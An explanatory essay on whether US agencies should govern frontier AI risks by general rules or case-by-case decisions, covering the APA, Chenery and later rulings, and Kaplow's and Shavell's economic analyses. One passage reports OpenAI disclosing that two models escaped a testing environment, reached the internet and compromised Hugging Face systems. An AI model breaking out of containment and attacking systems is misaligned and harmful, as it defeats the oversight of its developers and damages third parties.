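# Rulemaking or Case-by-Case Enforcement for Fast-Moving AI Risks

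## What is the difference between governing by rule and governing by case?

A government can control a risky activity by writing general rules in advance or by deciding matters one company and one product at a time. In US administrative law, the first method is called rulemaking. An agency makes a forward-looking regulation, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments ("notice and comment"). The second is adjudication, in which an agency issues an order that decides a particular party's position. Most federal agencies can use both methods, according to H2O's *Agency Choice of Policy Instrument*, a chapter of an open law-school casebook, though some rely heavily on one. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees dealings between employers and unions, almost always adjudicates. Under the Supreme Court's Chenery doctrine, agencies are mostly free to choose between the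 two.

Since 2026 the choice between governing by rule and by case has mattered a good deal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time (each law draws the line differently). One example is a demand that developers test a new model for dangerous cyber abilities, such as breaking into other people's computers, before releasing it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump asked for something close to this in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. A government that wanted to require the test could use several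 legal routes.

### One demand, imposed five ways

If Congress gave an agency power over frontier models, the agency could issue a general rule requiring every developer of such a model to run cyber tests before release. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, lays down the steps. The agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though H2O's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* points out that the substantive work starts long before the notice. The agency then takes and considers written comments from anyone interested. Finally, it publishes the text of the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, ordinarily at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The final rule binds every developer within its terms, including companies founded after the agency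 wrote it.

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds, for good cause, that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies use this exception to issue interim final rules, which take effect at once and are opened to comment afterwards. Section 553 of the Act also does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, a significant exception for a technology that officials treat as a national security matter.

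A legislature can also write the general rule itself. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. In Congress, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risk assessments by the time they deploy it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

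A licence decision reaches the same test through a single application. The developer asks permission to release a named model, and the agency examines the test results and grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. Its order binds that developer for that model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would set up such a system for advanced models. A commentary in Just Security argued that a president would need an existing statutory power or a new law to impose a mandatory permit. The June order invoked no such power and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, although NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the section containing that disclaimer also sets up the benchmark a mandatory system would need.

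Export control law already contains a power of this kind. The Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, which creates an export licence requirement for that company alone, covering a stated item or transaction. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

In an enforcement action, the government accuses a particular party, before an agency or a court, of having broken an existing law. Say a developer releases a model without any cyber testing and criminals use it to break into hospitals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might allege that the untested release was an unfair practice, even though no regulation mentioned testing. If a statute requires a hearing on the record, the procedure resembles a trial without a jury. An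 administrative law judge presides, the parties cross-examine witnesses, and the officials who investigated or prosecuted the case may not advise on the decision.

The resulting order binds only the accused company, though its competitors will read it closely. Many cases end earlier, when the company signs a consent order, a settlement in which it accepts binding terms without a trial of the agency's legal theory. Those terms could require cyber tests for every model the company releases in the next twenty years, even though the case was about past conduct. The company's main protection against surprise is fair notice, the due process requirement that people be able to find out what the law requires before the government penalises them.

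Guidance is an agency's non-binding statement of how it reads the law or intends to use its powers. An agency could announce that it regards cyber testing before release as part of responsible practice. Section 553 exempts interpretative rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment and from the 30-day wait, so the agency could publish and revise its guidance quickly. Bodies without regulatory powers can issue technical advice that has a similar effect. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) gives the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are not binding, though companies often adopt them.

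The framework that followed from the June order has no more legal force than guidance, and outsiders cannot read it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the government had completed the framework by its August deadline. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models it covers.

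Companies may refuse the government's requests, but a source told Axios that the framework relies on their wanting to be in its "good graces". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further, arguing that the programme is voluntary in name only because developers had just watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after the models' removal, OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request. The timing fits the think tank's reading, but OpenAI's statement mentioned only the request and its continuing engagement with the government, so it is still an inference that the company acted out of fear of export controls.

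A private damages suit needs no agency. A hospital that lost patient records in an attack can sue the developer for negligence, and a court decides under ordinary civil procedure whether a reasonable developer would have tested the model first. The judgment binds only the two parties, but it influences other developers through precedent and their lawyers' advice. The hospital has to show a concrete injury. Sharma and Rozenshtein consider this requirement a significant barrier because the harms of AI may be diffuse or indirect, whereas an agency can act on a risk before it harms anyone. A House discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would strengthen private suits by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

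### Rules, orders and licences in the Administrative Procedure Act

Section 551 of the Act, also in the National Archives text, defines the key terms. A rule is an agency statement with future effect that carries out, interprets or lays down law or policy. An order is an agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, including licensing. A licence is almost any form of official permission, such as a permit, certificate, approval, registration or exemption. Licensing includes granting, refusing, suspending or revoking a licence, as well as attaching conditions to it. An agency that approved or blocked one AI model under a licensing statute would therefore be adjudicating, even if nobody had accused the developer of wrongdoing.

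The Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule to include statements of "general or particular applicability", so a rule can address a single company. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) gives the example of an agency setting future rates for one named utility. The words "or particular" were apparently included to let agencies do such work under the more flexible procedures for rulemaking, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, an overview from ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure. The Department of Justice distinguished rulemaking from adjudication by function. Rulemaking regulates future conduct and depends on policy, while adjudication settles past and present rights and often has an "accusatory flavor". Licensing counts as adjudication because Congress wrote it into the definition, even though a licence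 governs future conduct. In everyday legal usage, rulemaking means making general regulations, and a rule for a single company is unusual.

The labels matter because the procedures differ so much, and adjudication can involve less procedure than its name suggests. ACUS notes that informal adjudication is by far the most common form of government action and that the Act prescribes virtually no procedure for it. Adjudication is informal when no statute requires the agency to hold a hearing on the record. H2O's *Adjudication* lists the minimum protections that remain, including the right to bring a lawyer, a decision within a reasonable time, and prompt notice of a refusal with brief reasons. Unless Congress or the agency had provided for more, or constitutional due process required it, a developer could lose months of sales on a frontier model without a hearing.

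### General or particular, before or after

Measures differ in whether they apply to a whole class or to a particular party, and in whether they operate before harm occurs (ex ante) or after it (ex post). The economist Steven Shavell did the standard work on timing. People often merge these two distinctions in the slogan "rules before, cases after", but all four combinations exist.

| | Before harm (ex ante) | After harm (ex post) |
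|---|---|---|
| **General** | A regulation under which every frontier developer must test for cyber abilities before release | A statute that makes every developer liable for damage its models do to third parties |
| **Particular** | A decision to grant or refuse a licence for one model | An enforcement action over one harmful release, or one victim's damages suit |

A regulator can govern by case before any harm occurs. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews each new drug application individually and decides before the maker may sell the drug. A general liability statute, by contrast, is a rule that covers the whole industry from the day it takes effect, but nobody can invoke it until a model has hurt someone. The prospect of paying damages may still make developers more careful in the meantime.

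The table simplifies enforcement, which follows a breach whether or not it hurt anybody. An agency can fine a developer for skipping a required test even when nothing has gone wrong, and general rules depend on this kind of enforcement. The table leaves out guidance because it binds nobody, but guidance is usually general and usually comes before harm.

The word "rule" can also cause confusion because it can mean either a regulation or a precise norm whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, such as a speed limit. A precise rule contrasts with an open standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, whose content a court or agency settles when applying it. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the costs of each. H2O conflates the two senses of "rule" when it credits rulemaking with the clarity of a "bright-line policy". Many regulations have no bright line. An agency could complete notice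 and comment and still adopt a duty to carry out "reasonable" cyber testing, which developers would come to understand only as cases were decided. Conversely, a licence for one model could name the exact tests and the exact score above which the developer must hold the model back.

A precise norm may also not be public. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model may well be an exact number, but it comes out of a classified process, and the order leaves officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The argument that rules give companies clear warning holds only for norms that are both precise and public, and some regulations are imprecise and give little warning.

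### Why frontier AI makes the choice hard

Regulating by rule usually takes less work than deciding case by case, because one proceeding settles the duties of a whole industry. The savings are large when the industry has ten thousand factories. In AI, however, Center for American Progress counts three US developers with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and a modest number of others, including Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, spoke of a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An agency could plausibly deal with so few developers individually. But having so few also makes individual treatment riskier, because an official who approves each release can help one competitor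 and hold back another. Center for American Progress worries about such favoritism and the secrecy that would hide it.

The technology also moves faster than most law. The think tank defines frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, so the category changes as models improve, and a regulation with a fixed threshold will in time cover models that no longer worry anyone. Critics of rulemaking argue that extra procedures and court review have made it too slow and costly, a problem they call ossification. Statutes can be slow too. Hashim and colleagues say the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is time, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Case-by-case action was much quicker in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April, and the model was under export controls by mid-June.

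The harm is also uncertain and might be very large. Uncertainty favours going case by case, because an agency can learn about a technology from each case and use that knowledge to improve policy, a process scholars call regulatory learning. But learning from harm after the event works only if the early harms are tolerable, and nobody can promise that with frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Days later two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026).

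The escape is also a problem for the demand at the start of this section, because the models did their damage from inside a test, and a duty to test before release would not have prevented it. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem because government evaluators would test models before companies deploy them, even internally. But those evaluators would still need a testing environment that the models could not escape.

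## Is an agency free to choose between them?

Congress sometimes chooses between rules and cases in the statute that gives an agency its powers. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, point out that the Environmental Protection Agency can set pollution standards only by rule, while the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission can impose sanctions only by orders in individual cases. Where a statute permits both methods, the choice is mostly the agency's, and the leading authority is still the Supreme Court's 1947 decision in SEC v. Chenery Corp.

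### SEC v. Chenery

The case began when the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its reorganisation. Under a 1935 statute, the SEC had to judge whether the plan was "fair and equitable". While the plan was taking shape, the company's managers bought stock to keep control of the reorganised business. No regulation forbade this. According to the appeals court in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the SEC conceded that the managers had acted honestly, disclosed everything and paid a fair price. The SEC still refused to let them convert that stock into shares of the new company.

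The SEC first defended its refusal by saying that courts had long held managers to duties of this kind. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that the SEC had misread those decisions, and it would not uphold the order on grounds the agency had not given. The case went back to the SEC, which took no new evidence and reached the same result in 1945, this time relying on its own view of what the statute required. The managers sued again, arguing that the SEC could not invent a prohibition in their case and apply it to purchases they had already made.

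The Supreme Court ruled for the SEC in *Chenery II*. Deacon (2024), in *Chenery II Revisited*, draws attention to the majority's point that the SEC had a duty to decide, which lawyers tend to neglect. The SEC could not approve a plan it thought unfair merely because it had never written a regulation on the subject. A licensing agency for AI would be in the same position if a developer applied to release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had foreseen.

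The majority also thought that rules were often preferable but that some principles "must await their own development". An agency could judge better than a court which method to use, so the choice lay "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". The majority accepted that an order might sometimes be invalid because it unfairly applied a new policy to past conduct, but saw no such problem here.

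Justice Robert Jackson accused the SEC of "administrative authoritarianism". In a passage quoted in The Laboratorium's *I Give Up* (2003), he summed up the majority's view as deference to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". According to Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation*, only four justices joined the majority opinion, Justice Burton concurred, Justice Frankfurter dissented with Jackson, and the other two took no part.

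Jackson's joke defeats the argument from expertise, at least on these facts. It weakens the argument from duty much less, because an inexperienced agency still has to decide the application in front of it. But that duty does not explain why the first people caught by a new policy should bear the burden of it. Deacon answers that some statutes let an agency exempt those people, and that under such statutes a court should make the agency explain its decision, whether or not it exempts them.

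Lawson and Postell want to go further and reverse the presumption. They argue that Congress itself cannot take away a person's property by deciding a case under a newly invented standard, so it cannot give an agency the power to do so. They concede that a litigant who made this argument directly to a modern court would be "quixotic at best", and they do not apply it to claims for government benefits.

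Deacon replies that policymaking through cases is unavoidable. Administrative law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions and to treat like cases alike. Suppose an inspector must decide whether a fence around a tiger enclosure is "appropriate". Once the agency explains why one fence is too low, it has a policy on fences, whether or not it meant to make one. A court that prohibited this would have to stop the agency from giving its real reasons. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it does not depend on cases being the better way to make policy. Deacon thinks rulemaking is plausibly better in many circumstances.

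### Two labour cases and the limits they set

The Supreme Court found one limit in NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co. (1969). In an earlier case involving Excelsior Underwear, the National Labor Relations Board had announced that employers must give unions their workers' names and addresses before an election. The board did not apply the requirement to Excelsior itself, but later cited the decision when it ordered Wyman-Gordon to hand over a list.

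A majority of the justices thought the Excelsior announcement was an invalid rule, because it applied only to the future and the board had skipped notice and comment. A slightly different majority nevertheless upheld the order against Wyman-Gordon. The plurality reasoned that the board had now applied the policy to a party, and that sending the case back would be an "idle and useless formality". So an agency may make policy in a case if it applies the policy to someone in that case. This is awkward, because the justices faulted the board for sparing a company that had no warning. Deacon would abandon the limit partly for that reason.

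In NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co. (1974), the board wanted to decide whether a company's buyers counted as managers. An appeals court held that the board had to use rulemaking, partly because it was reversing a long-standing policy on which industry and labour had relied. The Supreme Court disagreed and left the choice to the board. But it said that using adjudication might sometimes be an abuse of discretion, and it noted that in this case nobody faced new liability for acting in good faith on the board's earlier statements, and there were no fines or damages.

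None of these three cases involved a fine. Chenery concerned an application for approval, and the other two concerned union elections and representation. They firmly support an agency developing policy as it grants or refuses licences, but give less support for announcing a new duty and punishing a company for having breached it. An agency must also follow its own regulations when deciding cases, and it cannot treat similar parties differently without explanation. *Regulation by Enforcement* quotes an appeals court that warned agencies against moving between cases "like a bee buzzing from flower to flower".

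### How courts influence a choice they do not review

Courts normally make agencies explain their discretionary choices, yet they rarely ask why an agency used a case instead of a rule. The law professor Elizabeth Magill drew attention to this puzzle in 2004. Her explanation, as Deacon recounts it, is that courts can leave the choice alone because they control its consequences and can make one method less rewarding than another.

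Deference from the courts used to be an agency's main reward for using a more demanding procedure. Under the Chevron doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In United States v. Mead Corp. (2001), the Supreme Court denied this deference to customs rulings issued without notice and comment or formal adjudication. In Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp. (2012), the Court also refused to defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations because the reading came as an "unfair surprise" to the industry.

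Magill's account explains the law better than it predicts what agencies do. Deacon doubts that officials respond predictably to fine distinctions in deference doctrine. Officials may also make policy in a case without choosing to, because the case raises a question that no rule covers. And under Mead, formal procedure of any kind favored deference, so a trial-type hearing could earn it just as a rule could.

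### Why agencies choose enforcement

Enforcement differs from licensing in this respect, because an agency chooses whether to file a lawsuit. *Regulation by Enforcement* (Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, 2024) places the motives for making policy through enforcement on a continuum, with caution at one end. An agency that does not yet understand a market can deal with one problem at a time, which limits the damage if it gets something wrong. It can also stop harmful conduct while it is still preparing a rule, or where it has no clear authority to write one.

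Agencies use enforcement to avoid the burdens of rulemaking. A rule exposes them to public comments. Since an appeals court ruled against the SEC in Business Roundtable v. SEC (2011), most rules have also needed a detailed analysis of costs and benefits, and a court might strike down a rule if the analysis is inadequate. An enforcement action requires neither comments nor that analysis. It also leaves one defendant to object, who may be weak and want to settle. In 2022, for example, the SEC accused three people of insider trading in crypto tokens and alleged that nine of the tokens were securities. It did not sue the companies that had issued the tokens or the exchange that listed them, though they had more at stake and more money to contest the allegation.

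A lawsuit can also change an industry's behaviour before a court decides it. Other firms may drop a product as soon as the agency files, and some will stay away from it even if the agency later loses. Agency leaders may also have political reasons to sue, such as pleasing the president or attracting press coverage. Or they may want a court to take responsibility for a decision they would find hard to defend themselves.

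Brummer and colleagues' clearest example of an agency evading rulemaking comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. It proposed a rule on trading platforms in 2018 and withdrew it in 2020 after the industry objected. The next year, on the day it settled a case against an unregistered platform, its staff published an interpretation that essentially restated the abandoned proposal. Evasion is rarely this clear, and a defendant who suspects it will struggle to prove it because courts rarely allow access to internal deliberations. The Administrative Procedure Act also has no clause against evasion. Companies have tried other approaches, as when the crypto exchange Coinbase went to court in 2023 to make the SEC respond to its questions about rules.

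Events do not always force an agency to rely on enforcement, and agencies sometimes write a rule even when enforcement is tempting. Around 2000, the SEC was worried that companies were giving important news to favoured analysts before telling the public. It considered bringing a series of test cases for insider trading but decided to write a regulation instead, with full notice and comment. Brummer and colleagues think rulemaking usually leaves an agency better informed than litigation does, because the agency hears from many more people than the parties to a lawsuit.

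### What recent rulings did to each method

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has changed the consequences that Magill described, and several of the changes make rules less attractive. In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), it overruled Chevron, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency can no longer earn deference on that question by using notice and comment. According to Deacon, the loss is limited because courts still review an agency's policy judgments deferentially. If a statute required "appropriate" safety testing, for instance, a court would decide whether the agency had power over a given developer but would probably give the agency some latitude on which tests were appropriate.

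The major questions doctrine is a more direct threat to ambitious rules. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), a case about shifting power plants away from coal, the Court held that an agency claiming extraordinary power needs clear authorisation from Congress. If an agency used an old consumer protection or trade statute to require every frontier developer to get a model tested, the rule would invite a challenge under this doctrine. When Brummer and colleagues wrote, the Supreme Court had used the doctrine only against rules and one order that worked like a rule. They thought this gave agencies an incentive to make policy through enforcement, though defendants had begun to raise the doctrine in enforcement cases too.

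SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) made some cases harder for agencies to bring. The Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in in-house proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment gave the defendant a right to a jury. The remedy mattered most, because civil penalties exist to punish and historically a court with a jury imposed them. The claim also closely resembled common-law fraud. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the reasoning could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

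The Court has since shown how an agency can keep much of this power. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the large mobile carriers for failing to protect customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. The carriers paid and challenged the orders under Jarkesy. On 4 June 2026 the Court rejected their argument by eight votes to one, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The FCC cannot collect a penalty itself. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department must sue within five years, and a jury then decides the case afresh, without deferring to the FCC's findings. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) described such orders as mere statements of the agency's views.

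Congress could copy this design for AI. An agency would investigate, publish its findings and propose a fine, and the embarrassment might be enough to make a developer pay. But a developer with good lawyers could ignore the fine and wait to see whether the government tries to collect it. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now do this, which would give the Justice Department more say over which penalties the government pursues.

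Jarkesy does not rule out governing by case. The jury right depends heavily on the penalty, and an agency also needs penalties to enforce its rules. The FCC, for example, had accused the carriers of breaching both its regulations and the statute. Many individual decisions, such as refusing a licence, involve no penalty, and a company that signs a consent order gives up its trial. The Court also recognises an exception to the jury right for certain historic categories of government business, including foreign commerce, which may protect penalties under export control law.

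### The president and the commissioners

The change with the least obvious effect on the choice is the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026. The Court held, six to three, that Congress could not limit the removal of FTC commissioners to cases of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, as it had since 1914. The decision overruled Humphrey's Executor, which had upheld that limit in 1935. The case arose from President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025. The only explanation was that keeping her in office was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

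The majority treated the FTC's power to make regulations, decide cases in-house and sue in federal court alike as executive power, and concluded that the president must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to members of dozens of similar commissions (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve in a separate decision the same day.

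The ruling probably changes cases more than rules, because the law had done more to protect cases from politics, as *Agency Statutory Interpretation and Policymaking Form* (Stack, 2009) shows. White House officials may discuss a draft rule with an agency, and the president's budget office reviews many rules before agencies issue them. But in formal adjudication, the Administrative Procedure Act prohibits private contacts about the merits, and in 1993 an appeals court applied that prohibition to the White House.

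The ban on private contacts seems to survive, since the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. A president still may not call an FTC commissioner to dictate the outcome of a formal case against an AI company. But commissioners now know that the president can dismiss them for deciding a case against the president's wishes. The ban never covered the earlier decision about which company to pursue, and Stack notes that politics already influenced enforcement priorities. The ruling matters less for the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June, because presidents could always dismiss its head.

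### Do the changes favour rules or cases?

An agency lawyer considering these rulings together in late 2026 might well advise against a major rule. It would take a long time, and opponents would challenge it under the major questions doctrine before judges who no longer defer to the agency's reading of the statute. Chenery still allows the agency to make the same policy one company at a time. If it works through licences and settlements, it will rarely face a jury trial, and it can still put some pressure on companies by threatening penalties, even after the FCC ruling. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a few consent orders could cover most of the industry.

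That advice gives too little weight to the agency's risks when a company contests an enforcement case. A new legal theory gets no more deference there than in a rule, and the agency may have to persuade a jury that a developer should have known about a duty nobody had written down. A precise rule would narrow the dispute to whether the developer ran the required test. The Supreme Court has also insisted in recent years that agencies consider how far people have relied on existing policy, which Brummer and colleagues think is hard to do through litigation. Slaughter adds another reason to prefer rules. When the president can dismiss the officials who decide each case, a rule offers competitors some assurance of equal treatment, and the next administration generally has to go through rulemaking again to repeal it.

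An agency working under an old statute currently has a stronger argument for proceeding case by case than for writing rules. That argument is strongest for approvals and settlements, and much weaker for punishment, where Jarkesy applies and the reservations in Bell Aerospace still matter. The resulting incentive to rely on approvals and settlements is worrying because officials can grant and negotiate them largely out of public view. A new statute could shift the incentive toward rulemaking. If Congress expressly told an agency to write testing rules for frontier models, the major questions doctrine would be much less useful to opponents, and the agency could defend its choice of tests as the kind of policy judgment that courts still respect.

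## When is it better to act before harm, and when to decide afterwards?

The Chenery doctrine leaves agencies mostly free to choose their method but does not help them choose well. Lawyers and economists often turn to two older analyses for guidance. Louis Kaplow worked out when it is worth fixing the content of a legal norm in advance. Steven Shavell worked out when society should regulate a risky activity directly and when it can rely on the threat of lawsuits to keep the activity safe. Neither was writing about AI, and their analyses support different conclusions for frontier models.

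### How many times will anyone use the rule?

A precise rule usually costs more to write than an open standard but less to apply. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) built an economic theory on that difference. To write a speed limit, somebody has to study roads and accidents and pick a number. A duty to drive reasonably is quick to draft, but every driver then has to guess what it means on each road, and a court has to settle the matter after a crash. The lawmaker works out the content of a precise rule once, while drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out what an open standard requires again and again. Precise rules therefore make more economic sense for conduct that happens often, and open standards for conduct that happens rarely.

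Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise rule on cyber testing of AI models would cost $10 million more to write than an open standard requiring developers to test "reasonably". Each time someone applied the rule to a model, it would save $500,000, because the developer would need less legal advice and the agency would spend less time arguing. The savings would cover the extra cost after twenty applications. If the rule went out of date before then, the open standard would have been cheaper.

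The number of applications equals the number of models a year times the number of years the rule stays useful. The table shows the overall gain or loss from choosing the precise rule.

| Models a year | Useful for 6 months | Useful for 2 years | Useful for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Loses $9 million | Loses $6 million | Breaks even |
| 10 | Loses $7.5 million | Breaks even | Saves $15 million |
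| 40 | Breaks even | Saves $30 million | Saves $90 million |

The first row roughly applies if the rule covers only the three leading US developers and each releases one or two models a year. The agency would then need five years to recover the cost of writing the rule, and few people would expect a technical rule on AI testing to stay accurate until 2031. Drafting also uses up some of the time during which the rule's technical assumptions hold. If they hold for five years but rulemaking takes two, a rule applied to ten models a year saves $5 million instead of $15 million.

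These results depend heavily on what counts as an application of the law. Kaplow includes the effort people make to interpret the law before they act, so a developer's internal check counts even if the agency never looks at the model. Updates after release can add more applications. If developers release ten models a year, and each needs a check at release and at each of three major updates, the rule is applied 40 times a year and breaks even in six months. A precise rule can therefore be worthwhile even if it covers only a few companies.

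Yoo (2024), in *Conceptual Frameworks to Guide When to Replace Competition Law with Rules*, applies Kaplow's analysis to antitrust law. Precise rules are also harder to write when conduct varies, and an agency has to update them more often when technology changes rapidly. For frontier AI, the second problem is more serious than the first. The leading companies all build large general-purpose models, so an agency can ask the same question about each one, such as whether it helps people break into computers, but the best way to find out changes every few months.

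Yoo also draws on the Supreme Court's antitrust cases. Under those cases, judges normally weigh all the circumstances of a business practice, and they ban a type of practice outright "only after courts have had considerable experience" with it. By that test, most precise rules on frontier models would be premature. But the test makes sense only if courts can safely wait to see many examples before settling on a rule, which may be true for price restraints but is much less clear for models that can attack hospitals.

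A precise rule also wrongly includes some cases and excludes others. Yoo gives the example of the voting age, which excludes some 17-year-olds who are effectively indistinguishable from many 18-year-olds. A rule that covers every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have the same problem. But these errors depend partly on how simple the rule is. Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law is from the question of when its content is decided. A detailed rule based on a model's size, test results and safeguards could make fewer of these errors than a standard that a court applies crudely.

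The table leaves out the part of the theory that may matter most for AI, which is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Under an open standard, they learn exactly what the law requires only after they have acted, and some will have guessed wrong. Saving $10 million in drafting costs would not be worth it if one developer misjudged what "reasonable" testing meant and released a model that caused billions of dollars of damage. The danger of a precise rule is that if the agency picks the wrong test, every developer will run it.

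Officials can apply either kind of norm before or after harm, so none of this settles when the government should step in. Shavell's work is about that timing.

### When can lawsuits keep a company careful?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the choice between regulating in advance and imposing liability afterwards depends on four considerations. The first is who knows more about the risk. If companies understand the dangers and the possible precautions better than officials do, it makes sense to let them choose their own precautions and pay for any damage. The others are whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A liability system costs little until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise every company all the time, however careful it is.

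Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this logic. The law leaves typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

Suppose a company spends x on a precaution, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best choice for society is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. A company that would have to pay for all the harm minimizes the same sum, so it takes the right amount of care. But a company whose assets y are less than h can lose at most y, so it minimizes x + p(x)y instead and takes too little care.

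In a second example, also with invented figures, a developer worth $20 billion is about to release a frontier model that has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A $0.5 billion precaution would remove the risk.

The expected harm to society is $2 billion (a 1% chance of $200 billion), so spending $0.5 billion to avoid it leaves society $1.5 billion better off on average. A court could order the developer to pay $200 billion, but its owners would lose only the $20 billion that the company is worth, so their expected loss is $0.2 billion. If they care only about money, they will not spend $0.5 billion to avoid it.

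The precaution would be in the company's interest only if the company were worth at least $50 billion or the chance of disaster were higher. The precaution is worth taking for society if that chance is above 0.25%, but for this company only if it is above 2.5%. Between those probabilities, the threat of a lawsuit isn't enough to make the company take the precaution.

A regulator could solve this by threatening a far smaller sum. If it requires the precaution and is sure to notice when a company skips it, any fine above $0.5 billion is enough, and a company worth $20 billion can pay that. This is the main economic argument for acting before harm. It assumes that the regulator knows which precaution to require, so it depends on the answer to Shavell's question about knowledge.

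### The four conditions applied to frontier developers

The largest developers are much richer than the company in the illustration. Alphabet, which owns Google, is worth many times $200 billion and would buy that precaution without being told to. But even a very large company can face harm it cannot pay for. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $4 trillion of harm. The developer's own expected loss would be $4 billion, so it would refuse to spend $10 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would leave society $30 billion better off on average. Real companies also care about their reputations, and some of their leaders are frightened of what they are building, so they may do more than this arithmetic suggests, but lawmakers would be unwise to depend on that.

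Developers know more about their models than officials do, but their advantage is smaller than in most industries. They know how they trained a model and what happened in testing, and officials mostly learn this from them. Even so, developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do. The government also has information that developers lack, including what its intelligence agencies know about hostile hackers. This may be one reason the June executive order assigned the cyber benchmark to the NSA. Officials are therefore probably well placed to decide which dangerous abilities a developer should test for, but they are badly placed to tell it how to train a safer model.

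Developers can escape lawsuits in several ways. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that opaque models and long supply chains make it hard for victims to prove what went wrong and who was responsible. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, it is unclear whether the American company is liable. An Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely implicated in a bribery scandal considered suing OpenAI, but the claim did not go ahead. The European Union has revised its product liability law partly to help victims prove their claims, but it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability.

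Causation is likely to be hardest to prove in cyberattacks. Courts usually ask whether the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. If criminals could equally well have used any of four similar models, there is only a 25% chance that any given developer's model was the source, and the victim may recover nothing from any of them. Courts have occasionally divided liability between manufacturers by market share, which would restore each developer's incentive to be careful.

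When a company often escapes liability, courts usually compensate by raising damages when it is caught. If victims win only one time in four, a court can multiply the award by four. This does not work if the company already cannot pay the original award. In the illustration above, a one-in-four chance of being held responsible cuts the developer's expected loss from $200 million to $50 million. Multiplying the $200 billion award by four does not raise that expected loss, because the company still has only $20 billion.

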